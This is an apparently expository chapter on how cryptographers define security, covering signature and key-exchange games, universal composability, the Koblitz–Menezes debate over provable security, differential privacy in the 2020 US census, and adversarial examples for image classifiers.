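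For example, suppose a program outputs two numbers, and a dishonest prover claims that both are 0. The verifier treats the outputs as the heights of a straight line at 0 and at 1, and checks that the line's height is 0 at a random point r. A line that isn't 0 everywhere is 0 at one point at most, so a false claim almost always fails. With Fiat–Shamir, however, r is a hash of the claimed output and a fingerprint of the program's input. The prover can therefore write a program that computes r itself and outputs r and r − 1. The height of this line at a point t is r − t, which is 0 at r, so the verifier accepts the false claim.

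Khovratovich and colleagues can do this for any choice of hash function. For any program and any output, they can also write a second program that computes the same function and then "prove" that it gives that output. Checking what function a program computes therefore doesn't protect the verifier, because security depends on how the program is written. The practical version of the attack works only if the verifier accepts a program that the attacker designed around the hash function. When the program can't depend on the hash function, the attack needs either a very deep computation or further assumptions. It also gives no way to forge ordinary Fiat–Shamir signatures, which don't involve proofs about programs.

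*How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a blog post about the attack, calls ideal models "bogus" because they can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world. For some purposes, cryptographers can replace the ideal model with hash functions that have a property Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi named correlation intractability, which means that nobody can find an input that stands in some specified rare relation to its own hash. In 2019 researchers built hash functions with enough of this property to make Fiat–Shamir sound for certain protocols without a random oracle. Most deployed systems still use faster, ordinary hash functions.

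### What Koblitz and Menezes objected to

Koblitz and Menezes had been criticizing security proofs since before several of these breaks. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) examined several typical results and found that some agreed with common sense, while others had conclusions that one could reject on intuitive but convincing grounds. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) found surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right, and concluded that even elegant ones miss many types of attack. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* similarly argued that formal adversaries don't fully represent real ones.

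They also object to loose reductions. A reduction is tight if solving the hard problem takes about as much work as the attack on the scheme and succeeds about as often. If the reduction is loose, the theorem may be true but guarantee little at the key sizes people use.

Kakvi and Kiltz's *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* gives figures for the RSA Full Domain Hash signature scheme. The signer hashes the message m to a number H(m), and the signature is the number whose e-th power equals H(m) modulo N, where e is the public exponent. A forger may request signatures on messages of his choice and must then sign a new one.

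The reduction treats H as a random oracle, so the wrapper program can choose the hash values that the forger receives. The wrapper is meant to compute the e-th root of some number y. For most messages, it picks a random x and sets H(m) = xᵉ, which makes x the signature. For a few messages, it sets H(m) = y × xᵉ instead, so that a forged signature on one of them would let it compute the root of y. But if the forger requests a signature on one of these few messages, the wrapper can't produce it and has to stop.

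Suppose the forger asks for 2³⁰ signatures, about a billion. The wrapper succeeds most often if it makes roughly one message in 2³⁰ a bait. It can then answer every request about 37 percent of the time, but the chance that the final forgery falls on a bait is only about 2⁻³⁰. So the wrapper finds the root about 2³⁰ times less often than the forger succeeds. To guarantee that forgery takes 2⁸⁰ operations, we must assume that inverting RSA takes 2¹¹⁰. At the key sizes that Kakvi and Kiltz use, this requires a modulus of about 2,432 bits, compared with 1,248 bits if the reduction were tight. With the shorter key, the proof guarantees only that forgery takes about 2⁵⁰ operations, which ordinary computers can manage.

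A small change to the scheme cuts the loss from a factor of 2³⁰ to a factor of 2. The signer adds one random bit to each message before hashing, and always uses the same bit for the same message. The wrapper can then prepare two hash values for every message, one whose signature it already knows and one whose signature would solve the hard problem. It signs with the first, and half the time the forger uses the second.

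Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that one extra bit makes signatures so much harder to forge. Goldreich asks how they can insist that the bit doesn't matter when the known proof depends on it. Both have a point, but later work supports Koblitz and Menezes's intuition. In 2002 Jean-Sébastien Coron published a proof that the loss of 2³⁰ is unavoidable without the extra bit. Ten years later, Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in it. Coron had assumed, without saying so, that the wrapper gives the forger a genuine public key. Kakvi and Kiltz let the wrapper use a fake key instead, under which each hash value it prepares has many valid signatures. The wrapper has one signature for every message, so it can answer every request. The forger will probably produce a different one, and two signatures on the same message give the wrapper what it needs. This reduction is tight without the extra bit,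 but it relies on a stronger assumption than the hardness of inverting RSA, namely that nobody can tell the fake keys from genuine ones.

Shoup had made the same complaint about the general proof for RSA with OAEP. Boldyreva writes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (2009) that taking that theorem at face value would require RSA keys of roughly 4,000 to 5,000 bits.

Other bounds are strong enough to be useful in practice. In 1994 Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway analysed CBC-MAC, a common way of computing authentication tags with a block cipher. Rogaway calculates from their result that if an attacker sees the tags of a billion one-kilobyte messages, his chance of forging a tag is at most 2⁻⁵⁵ higher than his chance of breaking the block cipher AES.

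### Goldreich's reply

Goldreich calls Koblitz and Menezes's claims "utterly wrong", but he shares their objection to the name "provable security". He thinks "provable" adds nothing to "secure", since a scientist shouldn't claim that a scheme is secure without being able to establish it. He also thinks they overlook that the change in the early 1980s was more in what people proved than in their use of proofs. Designers could already prove things about their schemes, for instance that nobody can find the key. Attackers later broke some of these schemes, and Goldreich finds it amazing that people blame the proofs when the problem was an inadequate definition of security.

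He also defends the use of proofs against intuition. He says an uninformed person would guess that zero-knowledge proofs don't exist for hard problems. Cryptographers believe they do because their existence follows from the much simpler assumption that some processes are easy to carry out and hard to reverse. He thinks intuition is especially unreliable in cryptography because the designer's intuition matters less than the attacker's, and the attacker acts second.

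Goldreich isn't much worried by mistakes in proofs, which he considers normal in science and a reason to apply the method more carefully. OCB2 partly supports this view, because its security claim was precise enough for Inoue and Minematsu to refute with a few lines of algebra. But a flawed proof that stands for fourteen years gives users false confidence, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that the word "proof" encourages this. Goldreich also asserts that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with rigorous analysis, which is plausible, but he offers no count.

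He partly agrees with his opponents about loose reductions. He says that theorists too often ignore how loose a reduction is because they are used to asking only whether it is efficient at all. He sees this as a bad habit that the theory doesn't require. The calculation for CBC-MAC supports him, since a loose reduction weakens the theorem without changing the definition of a forgery.

The two sides disagree most sharply about contrived counterexamples. Koblitz and Menezes took them as a sign that researchers had looked for realistic ones and failed. Goldreich answered that the researchers may never have looked, and that what seems contrived in one setting may be natural in another. Unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived too. He wanted to abolish the random oracle model, or at least to use it only to expose bad designs. The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues nineteen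 years later supports his warning, because people used the protocol it attacked. The attack doesn't show that random oracle proofs are worthless, since OAEP and ordinary signatures have survived without any other general proof of their security.

The complaint that definitions miss real attacks is the one that challenges the method itself. Goldreich writes that the only assumptions one can justify about an adversary concern its computational abilities. Yet every security game also assumes something about what the adversary gets to see. Kocher's attacker needed a clock but no unusual computing power, and the attackers of SSH only had to deliver packets in pieces. Goldreich's remark about inadequate definitions covers these cases, but it gives designers no way to recognize an inadequate definition in advance. He says that whether a discipline's basic models suit reality is a matter of intuition.

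A precise definition makes a scheme easier to repair once someone has found an attack. Paterson and Watson could identify the assumption that packets arrive whole, replace it, and prove a new theorem about SSH. The same approach has worked less well for leakage, because nobody can say as precisely what information a chip leaks.

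## One definition per task or one framework for all: signatures, key exchange and universal composability

Random-looking bits, secrecy against eavesdroppers, secrecy against chosen-ciphertext attacks and authenticated encryption each have their own definition. Anyone who cites cryptography to support a single theory of AI misalignment has to account for this variety. Cryptographers have reduced that variety by merging lists of attacks into one strong definition for a task, and by developing a framework, introduced in 2001, that can express nearly all their goals in the same form.

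### Digital signatures: two lists and one definition

In Diffie and Hellman's proposal for digital signatures, the signer applies the inverse of a trapdoor function to the message, and anyone can check the signature by applying the function itself. With the toy RSA key from earlier, where N is 77 and the public power is 7, the signature on the message 2 is 30, because 30⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 77.

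Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called signature schemes secure without saying against which attack. It was no surprise, they thought, when an unforeseen attack later broke such a scheme. They sorted attacks by what the adversary sees before it tries to forge a signature:

- **Key-only attack.** It sees only the public key.
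- **Known-message attack.** It also sees signatures on messages it did not choose.
- **Generic chosen-message attack.** It chooses a list of messages for signing, without regard to the signer's public key.
- **Directed chosen-message attack.** It chooses the list after seeing the public key, but before seeing any signatures.
- **Adaptive chosen-message attack.** It chooses each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.

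They also ranked the possible successes, starting with the worst for the signer:

- **Total break.** The adversary finds the secret key.
- **Universal forgery.** It finds some other efficient way to sign any message.
- **Selective forgery.** It signs one particular message that it picked in advance.
- **Existential forgery.** It signs at least one new message, which may be nonsense.

Plain RSA does badly on both lists. Anyone can pick 5 as a signature and compute 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 47 when divided by 77, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 47. This existential forgery needs only the public key. To forge a signature on 6, an attacker can ask the signer to sign 2 and 3, receive 30 and 38, and multiply them. The product, 1,140, leaves a remainder of 62, the correct signature on 6.

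Five attacks and four kinds of success make twenty combinations, but nobody needs twenty definitions. An adversary who can choose messages adaptively can also choose them in advance, and one who has the secret key can also sign a single message. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required that the strongest attack fail to achieve even the weakest forgery. A scheme that meets this requirement resists all twenty combinations. As a security game, it takes three steps:

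1. The signer generates a pair of keys, and the adversary gets the public one.
2. The adversary submits messages one at a time and receives a signature on each.
3. The adversary names a message it never submitted, together with a signature. It wins if the signature is valid.

A signature scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only a negligible probability of forging a signature on a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues justified allowing adaptive attacks with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less any document people bring. They conceded that an existential forgery may be only a minor nuisance. But because the definition counts every forgery, nobody has to decide in advance which messages matter.

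Many cryptographers thought no scheme could both meet this requirement and have a proof based on factoring. They reasoned that if forged signatures help someone factor the signer's public number, the signer's genuine signatures should help too, as the receiver's answers do in the attack on Rabin's encryption scheme. Hugh Williams made this argument in 1980, and Goldwasser and colleagues add that Rivest had misled him.

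Their own scheme avoids the problem by using two public numbers whose factors the signer keeps secret. In outline, the wrapper program in the reduction chooses one number itself, so it knows that number's factors and can produce every signature the adversary requests. The other is the number it is trying to factor. The requested signatures can't help anyone factor that second number, because the wrapper can produce them without knowing its factors, but a signature the adversary forges can.

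Other cryptographers set out to meet the requirement. Bellare and Micali's *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function* met it with a scheme that didn't depend on factoring. Cramer and Damgård's *Secure Signature Schemes based on Interactive Protocols* (1994) called the requirement security "in the strongest sense" of the 1988 paper.

Ranking the attacks covers everything on the lists, but it can't reveal what the lists leave out. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that there might be other ways to break a scheme, including some of a different kind. For example, someone who changes a valid signature into another valid signature on the same message doesn't win their game. Encryption needed more work than signatures because the order of the goals in the 1998 grid of definitions was not obvious, and cryptographers had to prove which implied which.

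### Key exchange: a definition that needed repairs

A key exchange protocol gives two computers a secret key for a single session. Each computer may run many sessions at once, and an attacker can move messages from one session to another, so the attack model is much harder to write than the one for signatures.

Rogaway's colleagues at IBM were interested in Kerberos, but nobody could adequately explain to him what problem it solved. One of the papers he read was a play in which a developer, Athena, keeps proposing designs and another character, Euripides, keeps breaking them. Kerberos is the design they have when Euripides runs out of complaints. Rogaway was dismayed, because cryptographers had learned to avoid this method.

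He and Bellare started with a simpler case, in which two parties already share a long-term key. In the model they developed in papers of 1993 and 1995, the adversary carries every message between the parties and can make four kinds of request:

- **Send.** It delivers any message to a session and sees the reply.
- **Reveal.** It gets the key of a finished session.
- **Corrupt.** It gets everything that one party knows.
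- **Test.** It gets either the real key of a session or a random one, and has to say which.

The adversary could win easily by asking to reveal the key it is being tested on, or the identical key held by the other party. The definition has to forbid both requests but allow the adversary to reveal other sessions' keys, because losing one key shouldn't endanger the rest. It therefore has to specify which two sessions, one at each party, belong together.

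In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway treated two sessions as partners if each had received what the other sent. Rogaway says this worked but depended on a detail that seemed irrelevant. Suppose a protocol's messages contain an unused bit. An adversary who flips this bit does no harm, and both sides still compute the same key. But their records of the messages no longer match, so the sessions don't count as partners, and the adversary is allowed to reveal one key and use it to pass the test on the other.

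In 1995 Bellare and Rogaway required only that some function exist that could identify partner sessions from the record of all messages. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the condition was hard to explain and use. By 2000 he and his co-authors had switched to explicit session identifiers. Under their definition, two sessions are partners if they share an identifier that no other session has and each names the other's owner.

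The 1995 definition also wrongly required the test to be the adversary's last request. Charles Rackoff found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some applications.

A made-up protocol shows how this can happen. Suppose a server sends the second half of a session key to anyone who sends it the first half. An adversary who can't guess the first half gains nothing, so the protocol passes. But suppose an application uses the first half as a one-time pad to encrypt a public announcement. Anyone who knows the announcement can work out the first half and get the second half from the server. The repaired definition lets the adversary continue after the test, so the adversary can send the server the first half of the string it received. If the server replies with the string's second half, the string is the real key.

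### Rogaway's standards for a good definition

From experiences like this, Rogaway concludes that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor choices or errors, but that these flaws don't greatly reduce a good definition's value. The history of key exchange supports this. Researchers used the model to analyse Kerberos, SSH and TLS, and each time they repaired it, they kept its central idea of an adversary who controls the network and has to tell a real key from a random one. Rogaway calls a definition robust if its central idea survives such changes.

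His main test of a definition is how many people use it and whether they find interesting things to say with it. He applies this test to the standard definition of a secure block cipher, in which an adversary can have any blocks it likes encrypted and tries to distinguish the results from those of a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. Few real attackers have so much access. But AES seems to meet the definition, and designers can use the definition to build simple schemes and prove them secure. Weaker definitions have not helped them do this.

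Usefulness is a sensible test of whether a definition helps people build things, but a poorer test of whether it is complete. Cryptographers used chosen-ciphertext security for years before anyone reported the discrepancies in it.

### One framework: the ideal functionality, the simulator and the environment

Canetti (2001) observed in *Universally Composable Security* that the original definitions for encryption, key exchange and several other tasks considered a single run of a protocol in isolation, and that cryptographers had to strengthen each of them for settings where many protocols run together. For example, a key exchange protocol could meet the 1993 definition and still fail to provide secure communication when combined with secure encryption. Adding each new setting to each definition makes the definitions longer and covers only the settings that someone has thought of. Canetti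 wanted a definition that cryptographers could apply to one protocol alone but that would guarantee its security alongside any others.

He built on an idea that Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson had published in 1987, which is to imagine a completely trustworthy party who performs the task for everyone. Canetti calls a program that describes this party an ideal functionality. For sending a secret message, it works like this:

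1. The sender gives it a message and the receiver's name.
2. It tells the adversary who is writing to whom and how long the message is.
3. When the adversary allows delivery, it gives the message to the receiver.

The adversary can therefore delay the message, but it can't read it or change it.

In the real protocol, the receiver creates a new pair of encryption keys for this one message and sends the public key to the sender, who replies with the ciphertext. For now, we assume everything they send each other arrives unaltered.

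To compare the protocol with the ideal functionality, Canetti adds a program called the environment to represent everything outside the protocol, including its users, other protocols and other attackers. The environment chooses the message, reads what the receiver gets and communicates with the adversary throughout. At the end it outputs a guess, with 1 meaning that it was interacting with the real protocol.

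When the ideal functionality does the work, there are no keys or ciphertexts, so the environment would notice the difference at once. A program called the simulator therefore takes the adversary's place and has to make up whatever the adversary would have seen. The protocol realizes the ideal functionality if every efficient adversary has an efficient simulator for which this difference is negligible, whatever the efficient environment:

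Pr[environment answers 1 with protocol and adversary] − Pr[environment answers 1 with ideal functionality and simulator]

For the message protocol, the simulator creates its own pair of keys and encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message. The environment chose the real message, so it could detect the substitution by distinguishing an encryption of that message from an encryption of zeros. This is the two-message game of Goldwasser and Micali, and the environment can't distinguish the two if the encryption is semantically secure. So an adversary learns no more from the real protocol than from the ideal functionality, which reveals only the parties' names and the message's length.

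This proof fails if the adversary can take over the receiver's computer after the ciphertext is sent. The simulator would then have to produce a secret key that decrypts the zeros to the real message, and an ordinary encryption scheme has no such key. Canetti's remedy is a special kind of encryption that lets the simulator produce one. If the receiver uses the same key for many messages, the scheme needs more than semantic security. A slightly relaxed form of chosen-ciphertext security is enough if the adversary must choose at the start which computers to take over. Cryptographers who use the framework therefore still need the older definitions to say which kind of encryption suits which protocol.

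### The composition theorem

Suppose a designer proves that an auction is secure when bidders submit their bids through the ideal functionality for secret messages. The composition theorem lets her replace every use of that functionality with the real message protocol. No environment can distinguish the two versions, even if thousands of auctions and unrelated protocols run at once and an attacker coordinates his actions across all of them.

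The theorem holds because the environment can represent anything outside the message protocol, including the auction. If replacing one use of the ideal functionality with the message protocol had a noticeable effect on the auction, an environment that ran the whole auction internally could distinguish the two. But the designer has proved that no environment can do that. When there are many messages, she makes the replacements one at a time, much as Goldwasser and Micali's reduction changed one message into another bit by bit.

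This argument requires that the environment can communicate with the adversary at every moment. In many earlier proofs, the simulator could return the adversary to an earlier point and try again. It can't do that here because the environment represents the outside world, which nobody can restart.

### Why bit commitment needs outside help

Some tasks are impossible under this definition unless the parties start with something such as a shared key or a directory of public keys they can trust. Cryptographers call this a setup assumption. Without one, a protocol can guarantee who sent a message only by never delivering any messages, because the receiver cannot tell the sender from an impostor.

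Bit commitment is a less obvious case. Alice commits to a bit, as if sealing it in an envelope, so that Bob can't see it and she can't change it. They can use this to toss a coin over the telephone without a judge. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces one of his own, and Alice opens her commitment. As before, the result depends on whether the bits agree.

Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) that no two-party protocol can realize bit commitment without a setup assumption beyond messages arriving unaltered. Suppose Alice is dishonest and sends whatever messages the environment gives her. The simulator has to give the ideal functionality a bit as soon as she commits. It can't restart her, so it must work out the bit from her messages alone. But then the protocol doesn't keep the bit secret, because a dishonest Bob could run the same program on an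 honest Alice's messages, learn her bit and, if they are using the commitment to flip a coin, decide the result.

One way around this is a common reference string, which a trusted source picks and everyone can see. The string can contain a public encryption key, for instance, and Alice's commitment can include her bit encrypted under that key. When the ideal functionality handles the commitment, the simulator picks the string itself, so it knows the secret key and can read the bit, which Bob can't do without the key. With such a string, Canetti and Fischlin needed only one message to commit and one to open. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) used the same kind of setup for computations among two or more parties, under standard hardness assumptions. With more than two parties, an honest majority can replace trusted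 setup.

The string brings back the need to trust someone, because whoever picks it could keep the secret key and read every commitment. In a 2007 survey of setup assumptions, Canetti wrote that the guarantee is only as meaningful as the setup is realistic. The protocol also can't share the string with other protocols, because then the simulator couldn't pick it and commitment would become impossible again.

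In *New Notions of Security*, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) changed the definition instead, giving the adversary and the environment some computing power beyond the usual limits so that the simulator can find the bit without trusted setup. Commitments that meet weaker definitions had existed for years, so the impossibility result means only that the strongest guarantee requires either some trust or a different definition.

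### Rogaway's doubts about general frameworks

In 2004 Rogaway called general frameworks like Canetti's probably the most important work then under way on definitions. Cryptographers' goals had become so complex that he no longer found many of their definitions and proofs convincing, and he hoped a framework would help. But he had four doubts:

- The frameworks' own definitions were long and complex, and still not always precise.
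- The definitions they produced for particular tasks were less intuitive than direct ones, and people assumed without always proving it that they were stronger.
- For tasks such as key exchange and commitment, the simulator didn't seem to match anything people wanted from the protocol.
- An ideal functionality might not capture everything that matters about a task. In a good voting system, for example, voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, which protects them from coercion.

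Later versions of Canetti's paper partly address the point about voting by letting a coerced participant give the coercer a false but convincing record of what her computer did, and by adding the same option to the ideal functionality. The framework can therefore express protection from coercion, but only if someone has already realized that voters need it.

The framework's later history supports the concern about complexity. Canetti first posted his paper in December 2000 as "A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols", and by 2020 he had revised it fifteen times and changed many important details. Some of the early ideal functionalities were also wrong. The one for authenticated messages didn't let an adversary change a message by taking over the sender before delivery, although no reasonable protocol can prevent this. Another, for networks that work in rounds, let the adversary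 stop the rounds from advancing, so it didn't guarantee delivery. These mistakes resemble the ones in the 1995 definition of key exchange. A framework gives cryptographers a general theorem about combining protocols, but they still have to define each task correctly.

Cryptographers also still use games for single tasks. Dowling and colleagues analysed TLS 1.3 with a key exchange game that descends from Bellare and Rogaway's.

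### Three kinds of unity

A field's definitions can have a shared template, a shared framework or a shared theory of what adversaries want.

Cryptographers use the same template, which Katz and Lindell describe, for signatures, block ciphers and key exchange. But someone has to fill it in for each task, and the template does not rule out mistakes such as Bellare and Rogaway's requirement that the test be the attacker's last request.

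Universal composability is a framework that applies one notion of security to nearly every task and includes a theorem about how the solutions combine. Each task still needs its own ideal functionality.

The standard definitions contain no theory of what adversaries want, so they don't predict attackers' behaviour from their goals. Goldwasser and colleagues count a forged signature on a nonsense message as a successful attack, whether or not anyone would want one. Canetti's definition covers every efficient environment, whatever its purpose. He describes several kinds of adversary, which differ in their abilities rather than their goals. One only reads a computer's memory, for example, while another takes over a computer and later leaves it. Cryptographers have studied participants with known preferences, but only in a small area called rational cryptography.

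Cryptographers can ignore an adversary's motives because a proof covers every efficient strategy that the attack model allows, including those with no sensible purpose. But they have to describe precisely what the users want and what an adversary can reach. Canetti's early mistakes show that this is hard even when the task is only to pass on a message.

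## Data privacy and image classifiers: two attempts to repeat the move

All the definitions so far come from cryptography, where designers had always expected an adversary. Researchers in two other fields have since tried to replace patches with a definition. Some wanted to publish statistics about people without exposing anyone, and others wanted to stop attackers from fooling programs that recognize images.

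### Removing names from a dataset

For decades, organizations that published records about people removed only the names and addresses first. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney showed how little this protected hospital patients in Massachusetts by matching their records to a public voter list, which gave names along with details such as dates of birth. A common repair, called k-anonymity, requires the publisher to decide which details an attacker might know and to blur them until each combination matches at least k people. But if everyone in a matching group has the same illness, an attacker who knows that someone is in the group still learns that person's illness.

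In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It assured customers that it had removed all identifying information. It added that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves, because it had released only a small sample and altered the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found no sign that the data had been significantly altered. They showed that eight ratings and their dates single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings are wrong and the dates are off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. An attacker could learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films.

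Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found very strong matches for two of them. They couldn't confirm these matches, but in both cases the best-matching record was at least 15 standard deviations ahead of the next. K-anonymity would not have helped Netflix. An attacker might know about any film, so the publisher can't list the dangerous details in advance.

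### Why semantic security fails for databases

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed a much more general goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. This is semantic security with a database in place of the ciphertext, five years before Goldwasser and Micali defined the term. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that no useful database can achieve Dalenius's goal.

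Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but together with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

The proof constructs a hint of this kind for any useful database. Suppose the secret is whether Gross has diabetes, and a count the database will publish is equally likely to be even or odd. An informant who has seen the data tells the adversary either "she has it if the count is even" or "she has it if the count is odd", whichever is true. The hint is useless until the database publishes the count, and then it reveals the secret. In effect, the informant has encrypted the secret with a one-time pad, and the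 published count is the key. For a longer secret, Dwork extracts a longer key from many published answers, which is possible whenever users couldn't have predicted those answers. Publishing slightly inaccurate answers doesn't prevent this, because there are ways to extract the same key from slightly different answers.

Encryption avoids the problem because only the receiver has the key, so the ciphertext can be useless to the eavesdropper. With a database, the user and the adversary are the same person. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, extended the result to very general notions of usefulness and privacy violation.

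Such informants are rare, but ordinary research violates Dalenius's goal too. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) discusses a study from the 1950s that followed 187,866 American men and linked smoking to death from lung cancer. Anyone who sees a young man smoking today can conclude that he is more likely to die of lung cancer, and his insurer can charge him more. The study harms him, although he wasn't born when it took place. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to keep their main finding secret.

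### Differential privacy

Dwork therefore gave up on limiting what people can learn about someone, and limited how much of it can depend on that person's own record. A randomized method K of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) is in S]

If ε (epsilon) is small, exp(ε) is close to 1, and every answer is almost as likely without your record as with it. The insurer may still raise your premium, but taking part in the study hardly changes the chance that it will.

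The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the clinic wants to publish the count with ε = 0.5. It adds a random number x drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at 0 and falls off equally on both sides. The density is (ε/2) × exp(−ε|x|), here ¼ × exp(−|x|/2). About 95 percent of the time, the published number is within 6 of the true count.

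Suppose the clinic publishes 104. The density of this answer is ¼ × exp(−2), or 0.034, if the true count is 100, and ¼ × exp(−1.5), or 0.056, if it is 101. The second density is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times the first. No published number can give a larger ratio, because one patient changes the count by at most 1. So even if an adversary knows every other patient's record and thinks Alice is as likely to have diabetes as not, he can be at most 62 percent sure either way after seeing the published count.

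In general, the noise has to grow with the largest effect one person can have on the answer, divided by ε. (One line of Dwork's paper inverts this fraction, but her theorem gives it correctly.) A table that sorts patients into fifty age groups needs no more noise per number than a single count, since adding or removing one patient changes only one entry.

If the clinic publishes a second count with ε = 0.5, the two factors multiply, and exp(0.5) × exp(0.5) = exp(1). The total ε is the sum of the parts, even if the adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Cryptographers call this property composition. An adversary who could ask for the same count 400 times, with new noise each time, could average the answers and find the true number. The total ε of 200 reflects this danger. An organization can therefore set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy-loss budget,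 and stop publishing when it reaches the limit. Older methods have no such rule. Abowd and Hawes point out that if an agency hides the sensitive entries in two sets of tables separately, someone who combines the sets may be able to recover the hidden entries.

Cryptographic definitions require the adversary's advantage to be negligible, but a negligible ε would make a database useless. If ε were one millionth, replacing all 1,000 of the clinic's patients, one at a time, would make no answer more than about 0.1 percent more or less likely. The published number would therefore reveal almost nothing, even about the patients as a group. Someone has to choose how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

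### The US census and the choice of epsilon

Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used forms of differential privacy. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, and *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes this as arguably its highest-stakes use so far.

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person. For three censuses it had relied on swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas. Its staff then tested how well this had protected the 2010 data. They reconstructed a record for every resident from a small part of the published tables, and 91.8 percent of these records agreed with the confidential ones on city block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For most adults, agreement on age meant falling in the same band of two to five years. The staff then used commercial databases to match the records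 to people, and correctly identified about a quarter of 276 million.

Only 41 percent of the matches were correct, so an attacker would often have been wrong. But 95 percent were correct for people who shared their sex and age with no one else on their block. Abowd and Hawes argue that guessing people's race from their neighbours' can't fully explain this accuracy, because that guess is always wrong for someone who differs from the majority on the block. Among such people who were also unique in sex and age, 89 percent of the matches were still correct.

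The new system added noise to the counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the results to make them consistent. It left the state totals, which determine seats in Congress, exact. Alabama sued because it expected the numbers it would use to draw voting districts to be inaccurate, but it later dropped the case. Small communities had the most reason to worry because, as *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* explains, the same amount of noise matters more for a small count.

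The Bureau responded to concerns about accuracy by raising epsilon. Its early test data used 4.0 for the file on persons, and the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced a rise to 10.3. In June of that year, the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 17.14. These increases raised the factor exp(ε) from 55 to about 30,000, and then to about 28 million. In the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*, Steven Ruggles, who directs a large population database at the University of Minnesota, says that the inventors of differential privacy consider such a high epsilon "pointless".

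Ruggles has a strong case about the theorem, because a bound of 28 million rules out almost nothing. But that bound is for the worst case, in which an adversary combines every table in the file, and any one table uses only part of the privacy budget. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on voting districts, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood.

The better evidence for the system is an experiment on the 2010 data, in which the simulated attacker could match against the Bureau's own confidential records. He correctly identified 75.5 percent of people with the original swapping, 46.6 percent with much heavier swapping, and 27.4 percent with differential privacy. Differential privacy was also far more accurate than the heavier swapping. Its average error in a county's number of children was about 10, compared with 256. Abowd led the adoption of the new system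 as the Bureau's chief scientist, and the Bureau chose the settings for both methods, so others might have got a different comparison. This is also evidence from a failed attack, the kind cryptographers had before 1982. It would have been unnecessary with a small epsilon, because the proof alone would have guaranteed strong privacy.

In June 2026 the Trump administration banned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Bureau to add any kind of noise to new statistics. The Bureau must publish less detailed figures instead or, as a last resort, withhold them. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), Census officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust because the advanced techniques are hard to explain. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026)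 acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the data available for small areas and groups. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicts that most people who draw voting districts would find the less detailed data unusable.

The state totals contained no noise, so some supporters of a ban were wrong to claim that the noise gave Democratic states extra seats in Congress. Although Ruggles had criticized the system, he told Talking Points Memo that ending differential privacy would have no political effect (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*).

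The dispute is about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and nobody in it has shown that the definition or its theorems are wrong. Older methods hid this tradeoff. The Bureau still keeps confidential how its 2010 swapping affected many of the published numbers, whereas it could publish epsilon for anyone to criticize. Stronger encryption was easier to introduce because web users who got it with TLS 1.3 didn't have to accept less accurate web pages in return.

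### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make such programs give the wrong label. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, define an adversarial example for a classifier f and a correctly labelled image x as a change δ that satisfies

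‖δ‖ ≤ r and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. One can also limit the largest change to any pixel, or the number of pixels that change. The limit r is the attack model, and the wrong label is the winning condition. One can quickly check whether an attack has succeeded.

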